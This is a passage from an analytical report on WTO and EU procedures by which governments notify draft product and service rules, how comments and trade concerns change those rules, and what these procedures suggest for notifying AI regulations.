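| Leading tuna exporter, after Mexico's complaint | TBT | 16.6% to 34.5% more |

The last row comes from a single case, Mexico's 2008 challenge to the American rules on which tuna could carry a "dolphin-safe" label. Davis and Li found that the countries most dependent on tuna exports, excluding Mexico and the United States, sent more TBT notices afterwards but not more SPS notices. The comparison is a useful check because the case concerned a label and fell under the TBT Agreement. If tuna exporters had just been getting better at paperwork, both counts should have risen.

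### Learning, fear or ambition

The biggest problem with reading the results as cause and effect is that states choose to join disputes. Matching controls for differences that researchers can measure, and difference-in-differences controls for those that stay constant over time. Neither controls for an unmeasured change, such as a government deciding to take WTO law seriously and then hiring trade lawyers, joining a dispute and starting to send its notices. Davis and Li cite China, which after joining the WTO in 2001 deliberately used third-party status to learn how the system worked. A government with that plan would probably have notified more even if no dispute had come up.

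Davis and Li checked whether third parties were already notifying more than their matches in the years before the dispute, and found no significant difference. This rules out a long, steady build-up but not a change of policy in the year of the dispute. However, while third parties sent 23.8% more notices about the particular products in dispute, the figure fell to about 9% once they controlled for the countries' other characteristics. The effect also varied a lot between disputes, and in a few of them third parties notified less afterwards.

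Even if the effect is real, it looks more like learning than fear. Governments that had just been sued had the most direct experience of enforcement, yet they did not change their behaviour. Davis and Li argue that these governments are unusual, because members tend to sue those that resist the rules. The data also included fewer than 60 cases of a country being a respondent in a given year, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But the first dispute mattered much more than later ones, which suggests learning, since each new dispute should renew the fear of enforcement. A delegate to the SPS Committee told Davis and Li that notifying "is a hard process to learn", and taking part in a case may be a good way to learn it. On that reading, the study partly supports the capacity explanation.

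Some of the statistics are also less reliable than the percentages suggest. Davis and Li report 90% confidence intervals, where 95% is the usual standard, so an effect that doesn't exist would pass their test about one time in ten. They use the logarithm of the number of notices, and because zero has no logarithm, they entered 0 for any year in which a country sent nothing. But 0 is the logarithm of 1, so a country that went from no notices to one shows no change in their data, while a country that went from none to two shows a doubling.

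This matters most for the tuna exporters, many of which rarely notify. Six islands that Davis and Li name, among them Tonga, Samoa and Fiji, sent an average of 0.49 TBT notices a year, so a 34.5% increase would be about one extra notice every six years. The list of 35 leading exporters also includes landlocked Afghanistan, Armenia, the Central African Republic, Laos and Mali. They are probably listed because tuna's share of a very small export total can jump when a trader re-exports a few shipments or a clerk enters the wrong code. Officials in Mali are unlikely to have followed the dolphin case closely. Three other countries on the list, Japan, Ecuador and Guatemala, were third parties in the case, so their response may belong with the results for third parties.

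Even a solid increase in notices would be weak evidence that the system was working better for the governments that receive them. Davis and Li treat each notice as a sign of willingness to cooperate, and they say they can't tell whether the notified rules complied with WTO law. Their categories for TBT notices don't include one for emergencies, so a notice sent after adoption under the emergency exception presumably counts the same as one sent months before adoption.

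Counts of notices also don't measure how much each notice contains. *Backtracking Under Scrutiny* (Lam 2026) collected 50,599 TBT and SPS notices from 2010 to 2024 and found that 20,292 of them (40%) had no document attached. The EU, by contrast, attached 1,062 pages to a single notice. Leaving out the document isn't necessarily a breach, since the treaty requires the draft only on request, but it makes commenting slower.

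Lam also looked at what might explain the number of pages attached. Richer countries did not attach more, and governments did not attach fewer when their producers faced stiff foreign competition, when one might expect them to hide protectionism. This counts somewhat against concealment, but only for rules that governments did notify, because a ministry that really wanted to hide a rule would not have notified it at all.

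### Notices after the Appellate Body stopped

The breakdown of the WTO's appeals process was an unplanned test of whether governments notify because they fear enforcement. Either side in a dispute can appeal a panel's ruling to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal and leave the ruling without legal effect. If governments notified mainly because they feared losing a case, the number of notifications should have fallen, but it reached a record in 2025.

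Trade ministries have kept filing notifications through six years without a working court, which is long enough for them to have noticed its absence. This is good evidence against the extreme version of the explanation, in which the whole system depends on such a court.

It is much weaker evidence that enforcement never mattered. The WTO's rules stayed in place after its appeals stopped, and *Enforcement of Multilateral Trade Regulation by Non-State Actors* (Alexovičová, 2024) points out that they don't necessarily stop binding members when dispute settlement breaks down. Panels still sit, and some members, including the EU and China, have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves. Lawsuits were also rare. Lam counts 113 requests for consultations, the first step in a lawsuit, and 24 rulings in the whole history of the TBT and SPS agreements. That is fewer than four requests a year, mostly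 about the content of rules rather than missing notices. A government that was never likely to be sued over a missing notice had little reason to become less careful about notifying when the appeals stopped.

Countries also wrote more product rules in the same years, and East African governments began submitting many notifications. The 2025 total also includes follow-up notices. It might have been higher still if appeals had remained available. Subsidy reporting seems to have got worse over the same period, so attributing one trend to the loss of appeals requires explaining the other.

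Davis and Li's findings suggest that any damage from the end of appeals would appear first among countries that haven't yet taken part in a dispute. If a country learns to notify by watching its first dispute, countries that have already done so will keep notifying. The others would lose out slowly, as fewer cases arose for them to join. Most of them send few notices, so the worldwide total would barely change. Davis and Li's data run almost three years past the end of appeals, but their main estimates cover the whole period together and so can't show whether the learning effect weakened.

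Governments may also care about scrutiny that has no legal force. Karlas and Parízek (2018), in *Peer-reviewing in the World Trade Organization*, studied the WTO's periodic reviews of each member's trade policy, which cannot lead to any legal penalty. In 95 reviews between 2009 and 2014, members still submitted 1,872 sets of written questions and made 2,910 statements. The EU and the United States were the most active, with China, Brazil and India close behind. The loss of appeals did not end this scrutiny, so a government that sends notices to avoid awkward questions from the EU or China has as much reason to do so now as in 2018.

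An AI notification system would probably have no court either. The WTO's record since 2019 is somewhat encouraging, because members kept notifying after appeals stopped working. But they had built that routine over 25 years in which appeals did work, and governments starting to notify one another about AI would have no such routine.

A better test would compare the WTO members that agreed to arbitrate their appeals with those that didn't, before and after 2019. But it would have the same problem as the study of third parties, because members chose whether to sign up.

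## Whether comments and committee talks change rules and avoid disputes

A government that dislikes another WTO member's draft rule can write to that member's enquiry point or raise the matter in committee in Geneva. Governments send written comments far more often than they complain in committee, but much less of the written exchange is public. Wolfe (2020) notes in *Reforming WTO Conflict Management* that the EU is the only member that publishes data on the comments it receives from other countries. So nobody knows how many of the 5,206 TBT notices of 2025 drew a comment, and the WTO doesn't count the drafts that changed because of one.

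### Written comments

Between 2005 and 2014 the EU sent 818 comments on other members' food and product rules and received 438 on its own rules. It raised 161 specific trade concerns in committee over the same period. Wolfe takes these figures from a book by Marianna Karttunen. On these figures, the EU took about one objection in five to Geneva, so judging the system by the committee agenda would miss most of its objections.

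Even the EU comments on very few notices. WTO members sent 2,147 notices of new or changed SPS rules in 2024, according to Food Safety News' *Countries gather at WTO meeting to discuss safe trade* (2025). The EU commented on 35 notices that year, about 1.6% of that total, as Food Safety News' *EU submits more SPS notifications in 2024* (2025) reports. Most of these rules probably don't hurt European exporters, so the low rate isn't necessarily a failure. The small number of replies is more worrying. In 2023 the EU commented on 32 notices and received ten replies, according to Food Safety News' *EU WTO SPS notifications increased in 2023* (2024). Some answers may have come later, or in conversation in Geneva. But if a market as big as the EU gets an answer less than a third of the time, a small country can hardly expect to do better.

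China, the United States and Canada comment most on the EU's drafts. The draft that attracted the most comments in 2024 set residue limits for dithiocarbamates, a family of fungicides, and drew queries from seven of the WTO's 166 members.

The numbers are low partly because a trade ministry usually needs a company to tell it that a foreign rule will cause trouble. The European Commission asks companies to send their views three weeks before the notifying country's deadline, so that officials have time to assess them and agree on a position. In a 60-day comment period, that leaves a company 39 days to find the notice, get the draft, translate it if necessary and work out what the rule would cost. This is harder when the notice has no document attached, which Lam found was true of 40% of notices.

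Wolfe follows one EU notice through the process. In December 2018 the EU notified its plan not to renew approval of chlorothalonil, another fungicide. Six members, four of them developing countries, had commented by February 2019. At the TBT Committee's March meeting, three delegations asked questions in writing and seven asked them aloud, including four developing countries that hadn't commented before. The EU answered in writing, and members raised the matter at two more meetings. The procedure worked about as well as it could, but the EU still withdrew the approval in 2019. Members have also raised a related complaint in the SPS Committee about EU residue limits for chlorothalonil and 15 other pesticides. By June 2025 they had raised it 20 times, with 27 members in support.

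US agencies publish the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule, so researchers can measure how comments affect rules in ways that WTO researchers can't. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters but not others. This is decent evidence that comments can change a rule, although agencies may already have been ready to make some of the changes that businesses requested.

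Foreign governments' comments would probably have less influence than American businesses' comments have on US agencies. A US agency can lose in court if it ignores a serious comment, but a regulator that ignores a foreign trade ministry risks only diplomatic friction. Both systems are biased toward business, because trade ministries mostly pass on what their exporters tell them. If governments commented on each other's AI restrictions, the comments would probably come mainly from AI developers and cloud companies. The people a restriction was meant to protect would have no obvious way to take part.

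### What members complain about

The committees' records are much fuller than those of comments. Cassehgari Posada, Ganne and Piermartini, who all worked for the WTO, analysed 555 concerns that members raised in the TBT Committee between March 1995 and March 2018 (*The Role of WTO Committees through the Lens of Specific Trade Concerns*, 2020).

Only 46% of the concerns were about drafts that the government had notified in time for comment. Another 22% were about rules notified after adoption, and 32% were about measures not notified at all. In 2006, for example, the EU complained about Chinese notices on wireless network products. China had dated the notices 31 January, and the rules took effect the next day. In 2011 the United States raised a concern about an unnotified Korean order requiring radio identification tags on whisky bottles, and asked for time to comment.

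These shares suggest that complaints partly make up for missing notices. An exporter that runs into an unannounced rule tells its government, which raises it in Geneva, where every other member hears about it. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues compare the complaints to reverse notification. The shares don't measure how often governments fail to notify, because members complain about only a small and unrepresentative set of rules.

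In about 16% of the concerns, members only asked for information. In the rest, they challenged whether the rule complied with the treaty, sometimes while also asking for information. Their most common argument was that the rule restricted trade more than necessary. Of the requests for information, 42% were for clarification of a measure, so even members that had seen a rule often couldn't tell what it meant.

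Raising a concern takes staff, and only 21 members raised one in the SPS Committee in 2024. Developing countries raised 60% of the 40 new TBT concerns about product rules in 2025, according to Business and Maritime West Africa, but dozens of the poorest members have never raised one.

### How many concerns members settle

In November 2026 the SPS Committee reviewed the status of the 640 concerns that members had discussed there since 1995. According to the WTO (2026), members had reported 326 as resolved and 75 as partly resolved, a combined 63%. Those reported as fully resolved make up 51%.

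A trade concern reported as partially resolved can still be far from settled. South Africa complained that Thailand was keeping out its table grapes, apples and pears. Thailand let in the grapes in 2015 and the apples in 2024, but South Africa was still waiting for Thailand to admit its pears when it reported a partial resolution in March 2025, according to the WTO.

The Goods Council, which also hears complaints, has a much lower resolution rate. According to the WTO, members had raised 241 concerns there by May 2026, of which complainants had reported 46 (19%) as resolved and 39 as partly resolved, or 35% together. For the other 156, the complainant had either said that the problem remained or said nothing.

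| Committee | Concerns | Resolved | Partly resolved | Neither | How the WTO or its staff decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPS, 1995 to 2026 | 640 | 326 (51%) | 75 (12%) | 239 (37%) | The complainant reported it |
| Goods Council, 1995 to 2026 | 241 | 46 (19%) | 39 (16%) | 156 (65%) | The complainant reported it |
| TBT, 1995 to 2018, excluding concerns that led to lawsuits | 535 | 475 (89%) | Not measured | 60 (11%) | Nobody raised it for 24 months |

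The TBT Committee has the highest rate of resolved concerns, but the evidence for that rate is the weakest. Its members don't report outcomes, so Cassehgari Posada and colleagues presumed that a concern was resolved if nobody had raised it for two years. They acknowledge that a member may drop a complaint because further discussion seems pointless. Complaints can also come back after a longer gap, as when members raised China's rules on testing medical devices in 2006 and didn't raise them again until 2012, when they began a discussion that lasted until 2014. Of the complaints that members raised at three or more meetings, roughly half seem to have ended.

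The SPS Committee's surveys allow a rough check on the two-year presumption. The Secretariat periodically asks complainants what happened to concerns that nobody has raised for about two years. They described 41 as resolved and 26 as partly resolved in 2024, and 55 as resolved and 19 as partly resolved in 2026. So about a third of these concerns (45 of 141) were only partly resolved, and this leaves out any that hadn't improved at all. If the TBT Committee is similar, its 89% is well above the true figure.

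Missing replies, by contrast, lower the SPS and Goods Council rates. In 2026 the Secretariat wrote to 39 members and heard back from 25. A government whose concern has been resolved has little reason to fill in a survey, and until it does, the concern counts as unresolved. Complainants reported 55 concerns as resolved in that one survey, about a sixth of all the resolutions the SPS Committee has recorded in three decades. The Secretariat has run such surveys since 2013, but it presented its first report on the Goods Council's concerns in November 2025, according to the WTO's *Members welcome progress on trade concerns* (2025). Some of the gap between 63% and 35% probably reflects how often members have been asked, and some of it reflects the subject matter, since a ministry can approve a shipment of apples more easily than it can abandon an industrial policy.

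The Goods Council's figures changed with the counting method. In May 2026 the Secretariat counted 108 concerns as resolved or partly resolved, about half of the relevant ones, according to Freight News. The Council then decided to rely only on complainants' reports, as its committees already did, and by the end of October the count had fallen to 85. The other 23 were presumably cases that someone other than the complainant had considered resolved.

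That leaves many SPS concerns whose outcome is unknown. Members discussed 73 older concerns at the November 2026 meeting, so those are still active. Even if all 73 are among the 239 that nobody has reported as resolved or partly resolved, the other 166 were not on the agenda. They are about a quarter of all concerns raised since 1995. Some ended well and others were abandoned, but the WTO's records don't show which.

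Relying on complainants also has a drawback that surveys can't fix. Wolfe explains that members are reluctant to report a deal, especially one that favours them over other countries. A large exporter that has found a way around a rule may not want its competitors to learn how. A settlement may also come from a favour on an unrelated issue, or from a change in which domestic lobby influences the minister. If a government complained about an AI export ban and won an exemption for its own companies, a count like this would record the concern as resolved even though every other country was still cut off.

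### Two withdrawals and a complaint from 2004

Business and Maritime West Africa reports that, at the TBT Committee's March 2026 meeting, the United States welcomed Spain's decision to withdraw a draft decree on consumer product labelling and India's decision to rescind its quality control orders for certain chemicals. Such orders typically require a product to meet an Indian standard and carry an Indian certification mark before anyone can sell it in India. The United States also reported that it had resolved a concern with Malaysia over alcoholic drinks.

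The system is meant for cases like Spain's decree. The government dropped the text while it was still a draft, so no manufacturer had to redesign a label and then change it back. India had already adopted its orders, and rescinding a rule is usually harder than dropping a draft because officials have to admit a mistake and some domestic producers will want to keep the protection.

It is less clear whether the American complaints caused either decision, or contributed at all. The EU can put far more pressure on Spain over a national labelling rule than the United States can, and Indian manufacturers that buy imported chemicals had their own reasons to want the orders withdrawn. Spain and India have no reason to explain in Geneva which argument persuaded them, so a researcher would need the two ministries' files to find out.

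The SPS Committee's longest-running concern is about bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. The EU and the United States first complained in June 2004 that other members were blocking their beef and cattle products because of the disease. They had raised the complaint another 53 times by June 2025, according to the WTO. The Committee meets three times a year, so the complaint has come up at most meetings for 21 years.

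This isn't necessarily a complete failure, because the entry covers the restrictions of more than 19 members. If a dozen of them reopened their markets, the concern would stay on the agenda because of the rest and still count as one unresolved case. Counting by complaint can therefore miss partial progress, but that doesn't explain why any country would need more than two decades to review a ban.

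Broad support for a complaint doesn't guarantee a result either. Fifty members have backed a complaint about EU legislation on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Members first raised it in March 2014 and had raised it another 31 times by June 2025. EU lawmakers answer to their own voters, many of whom care about pesticide residues, and not to the complaining governments.

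Some complaints lead to changes even though they are never settled. Members discussed the EU's main chemicals law, REACH, at 37 meetings between 2003 and 2017, and 34 members raised it at least once. The discussions influenced the law while the EU was drafting it, and after it took effect in 2007, the EU added help for small companies and technical assistance for developing countries. Members also discussed India's certification rules for tyres at 33 meetings from 2006 to 2017. Over that period, India modified the rules several times and repeatedly delayed their start. No member brought a legal case over either measure.

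Changing a rule doesn't always improve it, though. From 2013 to 2016, 12 members complained about Chile's plan to address widespread obesity by putting warnings on food high in sugar, salt, saturated fat or calories. Large food producers used the complaint to press Chilean regulators, and it affected the label's final design and helped extend the deadline for using it. An exporter would call this a success for the comment process, but a Chilean doctor might disagree. Resolution rates can't settle the question because they measure whether the complainant is satisfied.

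### Whether the talks prevented lawsuits

Very few concerns become lawsuits. Between 1995 and early 2019, by Wolfe's count, members sent 34,000 TBT notices and raised 580 concerns, and six disputes went as far as an Appellate Body report. Horn, Mavroidis and Wijkström, in *In the Shadow of the DSU*, looked at both the SPS and TBT committees and concluded that their work on concerns appears to help significantly in defusing friction. (The DSU is the WTO's rulebook for lawsuits.)

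The record doesn't show how many of these concerns would have led to disputes if members had had no committee to talk in. Of the 555 concerns that Cassehgari Posada and colleagues studied, 20 led to disputes. If members would otherwise have brought disputes over 10% of the concerns, or about 55, the talks prevented about 35. If they would have brought disputes over 4%, or about 22, the talks prevented about two.

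The true figure is probably nearer the low end. Legal fees can run into millions of dollars, and a small country that wins may not import enough from the loser to retaliate effectively. Many concerns were also never serious quarrels. Of the 475 that Cassehgari Posada and colleagues presumed resolved, members raised and dropped 55% within the same year. Australia's request for a translation of a Vietnamese draft decree, for example, was not going to lead to a lawsuit, so counting requests like it as avoided disputes would overstate how many were avoided.

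The best attempt at a comparison groups members' concerns by whether the rule was still a draft or already adopted. Of the 289 concerns about draft rules, 7 (2.4%) led to a dispute, compared with 13 of the 266 (4.9%) about adopted rules. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues argue that early notice helps prevent disputes because officials can accommodate an objection more easily while a text is still a draft.

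This is plausible, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Even if drafts and adopted rules were equally likely to end in a lawsuit, a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in eight. The concerns also aren't independent. Five came from a single quarrel, in which Russia banned Ukrainian confectionery and then other Ukrainian goods as relations collapsed. These five presumably involved bans already in force, and counting them as one case would leave 9 lawsuits out of 262 concerns about adopted rules, or 3.4%, and shrink the gap to one percentage point.

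There is also a selection problem, because the adopted rules include those that governments notified late or not at all. A government that skips the comment period may never have meant to compromise, and it might have ended up in court even if it had sent its draft on time.

Members had filed 54 disputes involving TBT claims by 2018. Of the 32 that had never come up as a concern in the Committee, 20 ended at the consultation stage. Of the 22 that had come up there, only four ended at consultation, and 15 went on to a ruling. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues think the Committee talks had already dealt with the easier cases, leaving the hardest to become formal disputes.

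That reading supports the idea that the talks prevent disputes, but two other explanations also fit. Governments may use the Committee more for rules that affect many countries, which are harder to settle anyway. Some may also use it to prepare a lawsuit. Wolfe notes that a member may raise a concern to find out which other countries might join a case as third parties. The other 32 disputes skipped the Committee, so more than half of the governments with a grievance serious enough to sue over didn't try the talks first. Cassehgari Posada and colleagues suggest requiring governments to try them before suing.

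The failed cases have more in common than the successful ones. Some of the disputed rules had strong public support, such as France's asbestos ban, which Canada sued over. When Indonesia complained about the American ban on clove cigarettes, the US delegate told the Committee in 2009 that the ban would stay, and Indonesia sued after two rounds of discussion. Australia's plain tobacco packaging law led to five lawsuits, even though some members had supported Australia in the Committee. The dispute between Russia and Ukraine over confectionery had other underlying causes.

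A government can also refuse to talk. The SPS Committee has a procedure in which its chair or another go-between can help two members settle a problem. Brazil asked to use it over its exports to Nigeria, and both countries had said they were willing to discuss the matter. Nigeria didn't reply in writing, which counted as a refusal under the procedure, and the consultations never took place, according to the WTO.

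Where talks do work, they may do so by affecting politics inside the government that wrote the rule. Wolfe suggests that a question in committee, with the hint that a lawsuit could follow, helps trade officials persuade other ministries to bring the rule into line. If so, the talks depend partly on the courts. Complainants have continued to report resolved SPS concerns since appeals stopped in 2019, which suggests that members can still settle concerns without a full appeals system. But this evidence is weak, because many of those settlements may have been reached before 2019.

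The TBT Committee has some experience with technology rules that governments justify on security grounds, and that experience isn't encouraging for AI. The United States complained that China was requiring information technology in sectors it deemed "critical" to be "secure and controllable", largely under a scheme that grades networks by how sensitive they are. It said the rules favoured Chinese equipment and intellectual property, and asked China to use international standards instead. Members had already been raising concerns about China's information security rules for several years. A restriction on frontier models would face the same difficulty. The government imposing it would say that safety or national security required it, many of its voters would agree, and the country complaining might well be the rival it was worried about. Comments could still improve details such as definitions,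 exemptions for researchers or the date when a rule takes effect.

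## The European Union's system, where courts can disregard rules that were not notified

If an EU country skips the comment round, its own judges may refuse to apply its rule, whereas a WTO member that does so can usually keep enforcing the rule. EU governments have had to notify one another of draft product rules since 1984. A 1998 amendment extended this duty to rules on online services, so it now covers some national AI laws.

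### What governments must notify, and how long they must wait

The current version of this system is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015). A government must send the European Commission, the EU's executive body, any draft "technical regulation" while officials can still make substantial changes to it. The Commission forwards the draft to the other member states. Technical regulations include compulsory requirements on a product's quality, testing or labelling; bans on products or services; and rules aimed specifically at online services. An online service is one normally sold at a distance, electronically and at the customer's individual request, which seems to include a chatbot subscription.

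Under the directive, unlike the TBT Agreement, the duty to notify a rule doesn't depend on whether it would significantly affect trade. The directive also covers some voluntary agreements between a public authority and industry. A European government that signed a safety framework with AI developers, like the one the White House was reportedly finishing in July 2026, might therefore have to notify it. But a rule on services has to be "of a general nature", so the directive probably wouldn't cover an order to a single company, such as the American one to Anthropic. Governments also don't have to notify laws that only carry out binding EU legislation.

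The government must then wait before adopting the draft. The standstill runs from the day the Commission receives it and lasts:

- three months in an ordinary case;
- four months for a rule on online services, or six for most product rules, if the Commission or another member state sends a "detailed opinion" saying that the draft may obstruct trade within the EU;
- 12 months if the Commission announces that a proposed EU law already covers the subject or, for products only, that it intends to propose or adopt one;
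- 18 months if the Council, where national ministers vote on EU laws, adopts a position on that proposal in the meantime.

A detailed opinion on a draft rule for AI services would therefore delay the rule by only one extra month. The government has to tell the Commission how it will respond, but it can still adopt its text unchanged once the period ends. The Commission may then sue it. The Commission and member states can also send milder comments, which don't extend the standstill but which the government must take into account "as far as possible". If the government later makes the draft stricter or significantly widens its scope, it has to notify again.

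An urgency procedure covers "serious and unforeseeable circumstances" that threaten public health or safety, among other things. For online services, it also covers public policy, particularly the protection of minors. The Commission decides whether the emergency is real, usually within several working days, whereas the TBT Agreement leaves that decision to the government. Governments made 346 urgency requests from 2016 to 2020 and the Commission accepted 283, according to the European Commission's *The operation of the Single Market Transparency Directive from 2016 to 2020* (2022). It rejected requests based on purely economic grounds or on a government's own administrative delays. It accepted 44 of Sweden's 46 requests and three of Greece's 16.

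So an outside check on emergency claims is workable, at least at about 70 requests a year. It might still be too slow for an order issued as quickly as the American one of June 2026.

### The alarm and the olive oil

The directive doesn't state what happens to a rule that a government fails to notify. The Court of Justice settled that in *CIA Security International SA v Signalson SA and Securitel SPRL* (1996), a case about burglar alarms. A 1991 Belgian decree, which Belgium hadn't notified, banned the sale of any alarm system that an official committee hadn't approved. In January 1994 CIA Security sued two competitors, Signalson and Securitel, for claiming that its Andromède alarm didn't meet Belgian requirements. The competitors asked the same court in Liège to stop CIA Security from selling an unapproved alarm, so the Belgian judges needed to know whether to apply the decree.

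The Court of Justice rejected the argument by Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom that the directive only concerned relations between governments and the Commission and provided no such penalty. It held that the duty to notify was precise and unconditional, so a private company could rely on it in court. The directive was meant to stop trade barriers before they arose, and the Court reasoned that this control would be more effective if governments couldn't enforce rules they had failed to notify. National courts therefore had to disregard those rules.

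The Court also had to explain why it had reached the opposite result in a 1989 case about an Italian town's unnotified waste rule. The waste directive only required governments to inform the Commission. It contained no procedure for examining drafts, and a rule could take effect even if the Commission objected. The product directive gave others time to react and made the rule's start date depend on their agreement or lack of opposition. This standstill was part of the reason a private company could enforce the duty to notify. An AI treaty that only required governments to inform one another would be closer to the waste directive, even if it had a court.

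The UK objected that disregarding a safety rule leaves a gap in the law. The Court answered that a government that needed to act quickly could use the urgency procedure. That helps a government facing a sudden danger, but not one that forgot to notify a sensible safety rule. Belgium corrected its mistake by notifying a nearly identical decree in February 1993 and adopting it in March 1994. A 13-month gap may be tolerable for burglar alarms, but it would be long for a rule on dangerous AI capabilities.

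In the second case, the government notified its law but didn't wait. In 1998 the Italian parliament was considering a law that would let sellers label olive oil as made in Italy only if the whole process, from harvest to packaging, took place there. The Commission heard about the bill and asked Italy to notify it, which Italy did in May. In July the Commission announced that it would itself legislate on the subject and asked Italy to wait 12 months. Italian leaders signed the law on 3 August, two days before even the basic three-month standstill ended, and it took effect on 30 August.

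A month later Unilever delivered 648 litres of extra virgin olive oil to Central Food, which refused to pay the bill of 5.3 million lire (about €2,750) because the labels didn't comply with the new law. In the Court of Justice's *Unilever Italia SpA v Central Food SpA* (2000), Italy, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that breaking a standstill was different from failing to notify and that only the Commission should be able to act on it. The Court replied that other countries need the standstill to examine a draft and propose changes, so breaking it has the same consequence as failing to notify.

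Italy and Denmark also argued that a directive binds governments and can't impose duties on private companies. The Court accepted this in general but held that it didn't apply here, because disregarding the labelling law created no new duty for Central Food and only removed its reason for not paying. This reasoning is legally neat but hard on Central Food, which had followed a law published in Italy's official gazette. To know that the law was unenforceable, the company would also have had to follow the Commission's dealings with the Italian government.

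Later rulings have kept the penalty fairly narrow. In a 2017 Portuguese case, the Court held that judges must disregard only the unnotified technical rule, not the rest of the law containing it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2022).

### Yearly figures and missing notices

Member states notified 3,553 drafts from 2016 to 2020, between 657 and 854 a year. The Commission sent detailed opinions on about 6% of them and comments on about 23%. Member states sent a further 243 detailed opinions and 475 comments, but several countries can react to the same draft, so these counts don't show what share of drafts drew a reaction. About 7% of the drafts concerned online services.

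In the year to September 2025, the EU countries and a few neighbours notified 787 drafts, according to the European Commission's *Notifications in the field of technical regulations (TRIS) and services (IMI)*. The Commission issued 40 detailed opinions and 59 comments, so it reacted to at most 13% of the drafts, less than half its rate in 2016 to 2020. Companies and the public can comment through the same website, and they sent 611 contributions on 94 of the drafts. The WTO has no equivalent, so people have to persuade their government to comment for them.

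The system changes drafts less often than its legal force would suggest. The Commission issued 212 detailed opinions from 2016 to 2020. Governments replied to 187 of them, and the Commission considered 89 of the replies satisfactory. Governments also withdrew 30 drafts after a detailed opinion from the Commission. Some of these withdrawals may also count among the 89 replies, so between 42% and 56% of the opinions led to a satisfactory reply or a withdrawal. The true figure is probably higher, because the Commission was satisfied with only three of 34 replies for 2020, and some of those discussions were probably still open when it compiled the data.

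Withdrawing a draft doesn't always mean a government has backed down, since one that changes its draft substantially has to withdraw it and notify the new version. But some governments clearly have backed down. Hungary withdrew a labelling rule for foods sold abroad under the same name but with different ingredients. Italy rewrote a decree on alarms that remind drivers of a child in the car, after the Commission objected to its approval procedure and to a requirement that the device call or message three phone numbers.

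Some of these measures have a rough counterpart in the WTO:

| Measure | EU procedure | WTO |
|---|---|---|
| New drafts notified, year to September 2025 | 787 | 2,718 product rules |
| Share of drafts to which one large authority reacted | Commission: at most 13% (2024–25) | EU: about 1.6% of food, animal and plant health rules (2024) |
| Objections that received a reply | 187 of 212 Commission detailed opinions (2016–20) | 10 replies to EU comments on 32 notices (2023) |
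| Objections the objector considered settled | 89 of 212 Commission detailed opinions (2016–20) | 326 of 640 SPS concerns (1995–2026) |

The biggest difference is in replies, which the directive requires for detailed opinions. The comparison in the last row is unfair to the EU, because WTO members have had up to three decades to settle their concerns, while a detailed opinion usually gets one reply within months.

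Governments also evade the duty, despite the risk that their rules will fail in court. The Commission found that almost every member state had failed to notify some drafts in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Most had missed ten or fewer a year, which the Commission considers relatively low, but ten each from 28 countries would be 280 a year, compared with roughly 670 that they did notify. Portugal notified only 19 drafts in five years, while Austria notified 258, and Portugal surely wrote more rules than that. The Commission's visits to capitals found causes such as weak administrative capacity in Bulgaria, poor coordination in Germany, Italy and Spain, and officials who didn't know the directive well. In April 2026, more than four decades after the procedure began, the Commission published new guidance on how to comply, according to its *Commission aims to tackle ‘Terrible Ten’ Single Market barriers*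 (2026).

A subtler way around the standstill is to call a rule a "fiscal or financial measure". This category covers technical rules that work through taxes or subsidies, and it has no waiting period. Governments applied the label to 194 drafts from 2016 to 2020 (the Commission's printed total of 149 omits 2020), and the Commission observes that they often misuse it. Some may have misunderstood the category.

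Governments also often fail to send the final text, which others need to see whether an objection made any difference. By July 2021 the Commission had received final texts for 71% of the drafts from 2016 to 2020. For the year to September 2025 it had received 30%, though some of those laws were still going through parliament.

### Italy's AI law

Italy's government proposed an AI law in spring 2024, before the EU formally adopted its own AI Act. It notified the bill on 2 August 2024 because three provisions contained technical rules. Agrati, a legal researcher at the University of Milan, describes what happened next in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (2025).

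One provision directed public bodies to favour AI suppliers that kept "critical" data in data centres in Italy. The other two concerned AI-generated content, and one required broadcasters to mark it with "IA" at the beginning and end of a programme. The Commission sent a detailed opinion on 4 November (5 November according to the law firm Hogan Lovells). It objected that "critical" was too vague and that a preference for Italian data centres conflicted with free movement. It also objected that the labelling rules overlapped with the AI Act, which already requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable. A member state generally may not restate or tighten an EU regulation that applies directly. The Commission warned that it might start infringement proceedings if Italy ignored its objections.

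The Senate passed an amended bill on 20 March 2025. It deleted the article on labelling. In the procurement clause, it replaced "critical" data with "strategic" data and made the preference for Italian data centres optional. It also replaced the bill's definition of an AI model with a reference to the AI Act, and loosened limits on the use of AI by professionals and judges. The lower house kept the Senate's version of the procurement clause. The law took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025).

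This is better evidence than the Swiss appliance rules, because outsiders can compare the draft, the main objections and the amended text. The Senate removed exactly what the Commission had objected to on labelling, and Agrati considers that deletion the most significant change. The Senate conceded much less on data centres. Agrati argues that the optional wording still invites officials to discriminate by nationality, and that Italy could still face infringement proceedings.

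The standstill probably had little effect, because even the six-month period for product rules would have ended in early February 2025, and the Senate didn't vote until late March. The Commission's legal argument and the threat of a lawsuit were more likely to have mattered. Italy also lost little by deleting a labelling duty that the AI Act largely covered. The dispute didn't settle whether a visible "IA" on screen would have made Italian viewers better off, since the Commission's objection was about who could make the rule.

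### Without a common court

The penalty works because national judges accept that EU law overrides their own parliament's statutes. It is hard to imagine American or Chinese judges setting aside a national AI restriction because their government hadn't told the other one about it. The Commission's objections also rely on shared law. It could tell Italy that the AI Act already governed labelling, but the US and China have no common AI statute to cite against each other. The Commission has staff who examine hundreds of drafts a year, and it can sue, whereas the WTO Secretariat leaves it to members to object.

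A court and a Commission aren't enough to make notification work. The EU has a separate directive on services, such as construction and the regulated professions, under which governments may notify a rule after adopting it. Governments sent only 65 notices under it in the year to September 2025, and 11 of the 27 member states sent none. No member state commented on another's notice. The gap between 65 and 787 suggests that governments take a notice more seriously when they have to send it in advance and wait, though it doesn't measure the effect of the standstill because the two directives cover different kinds of rules.

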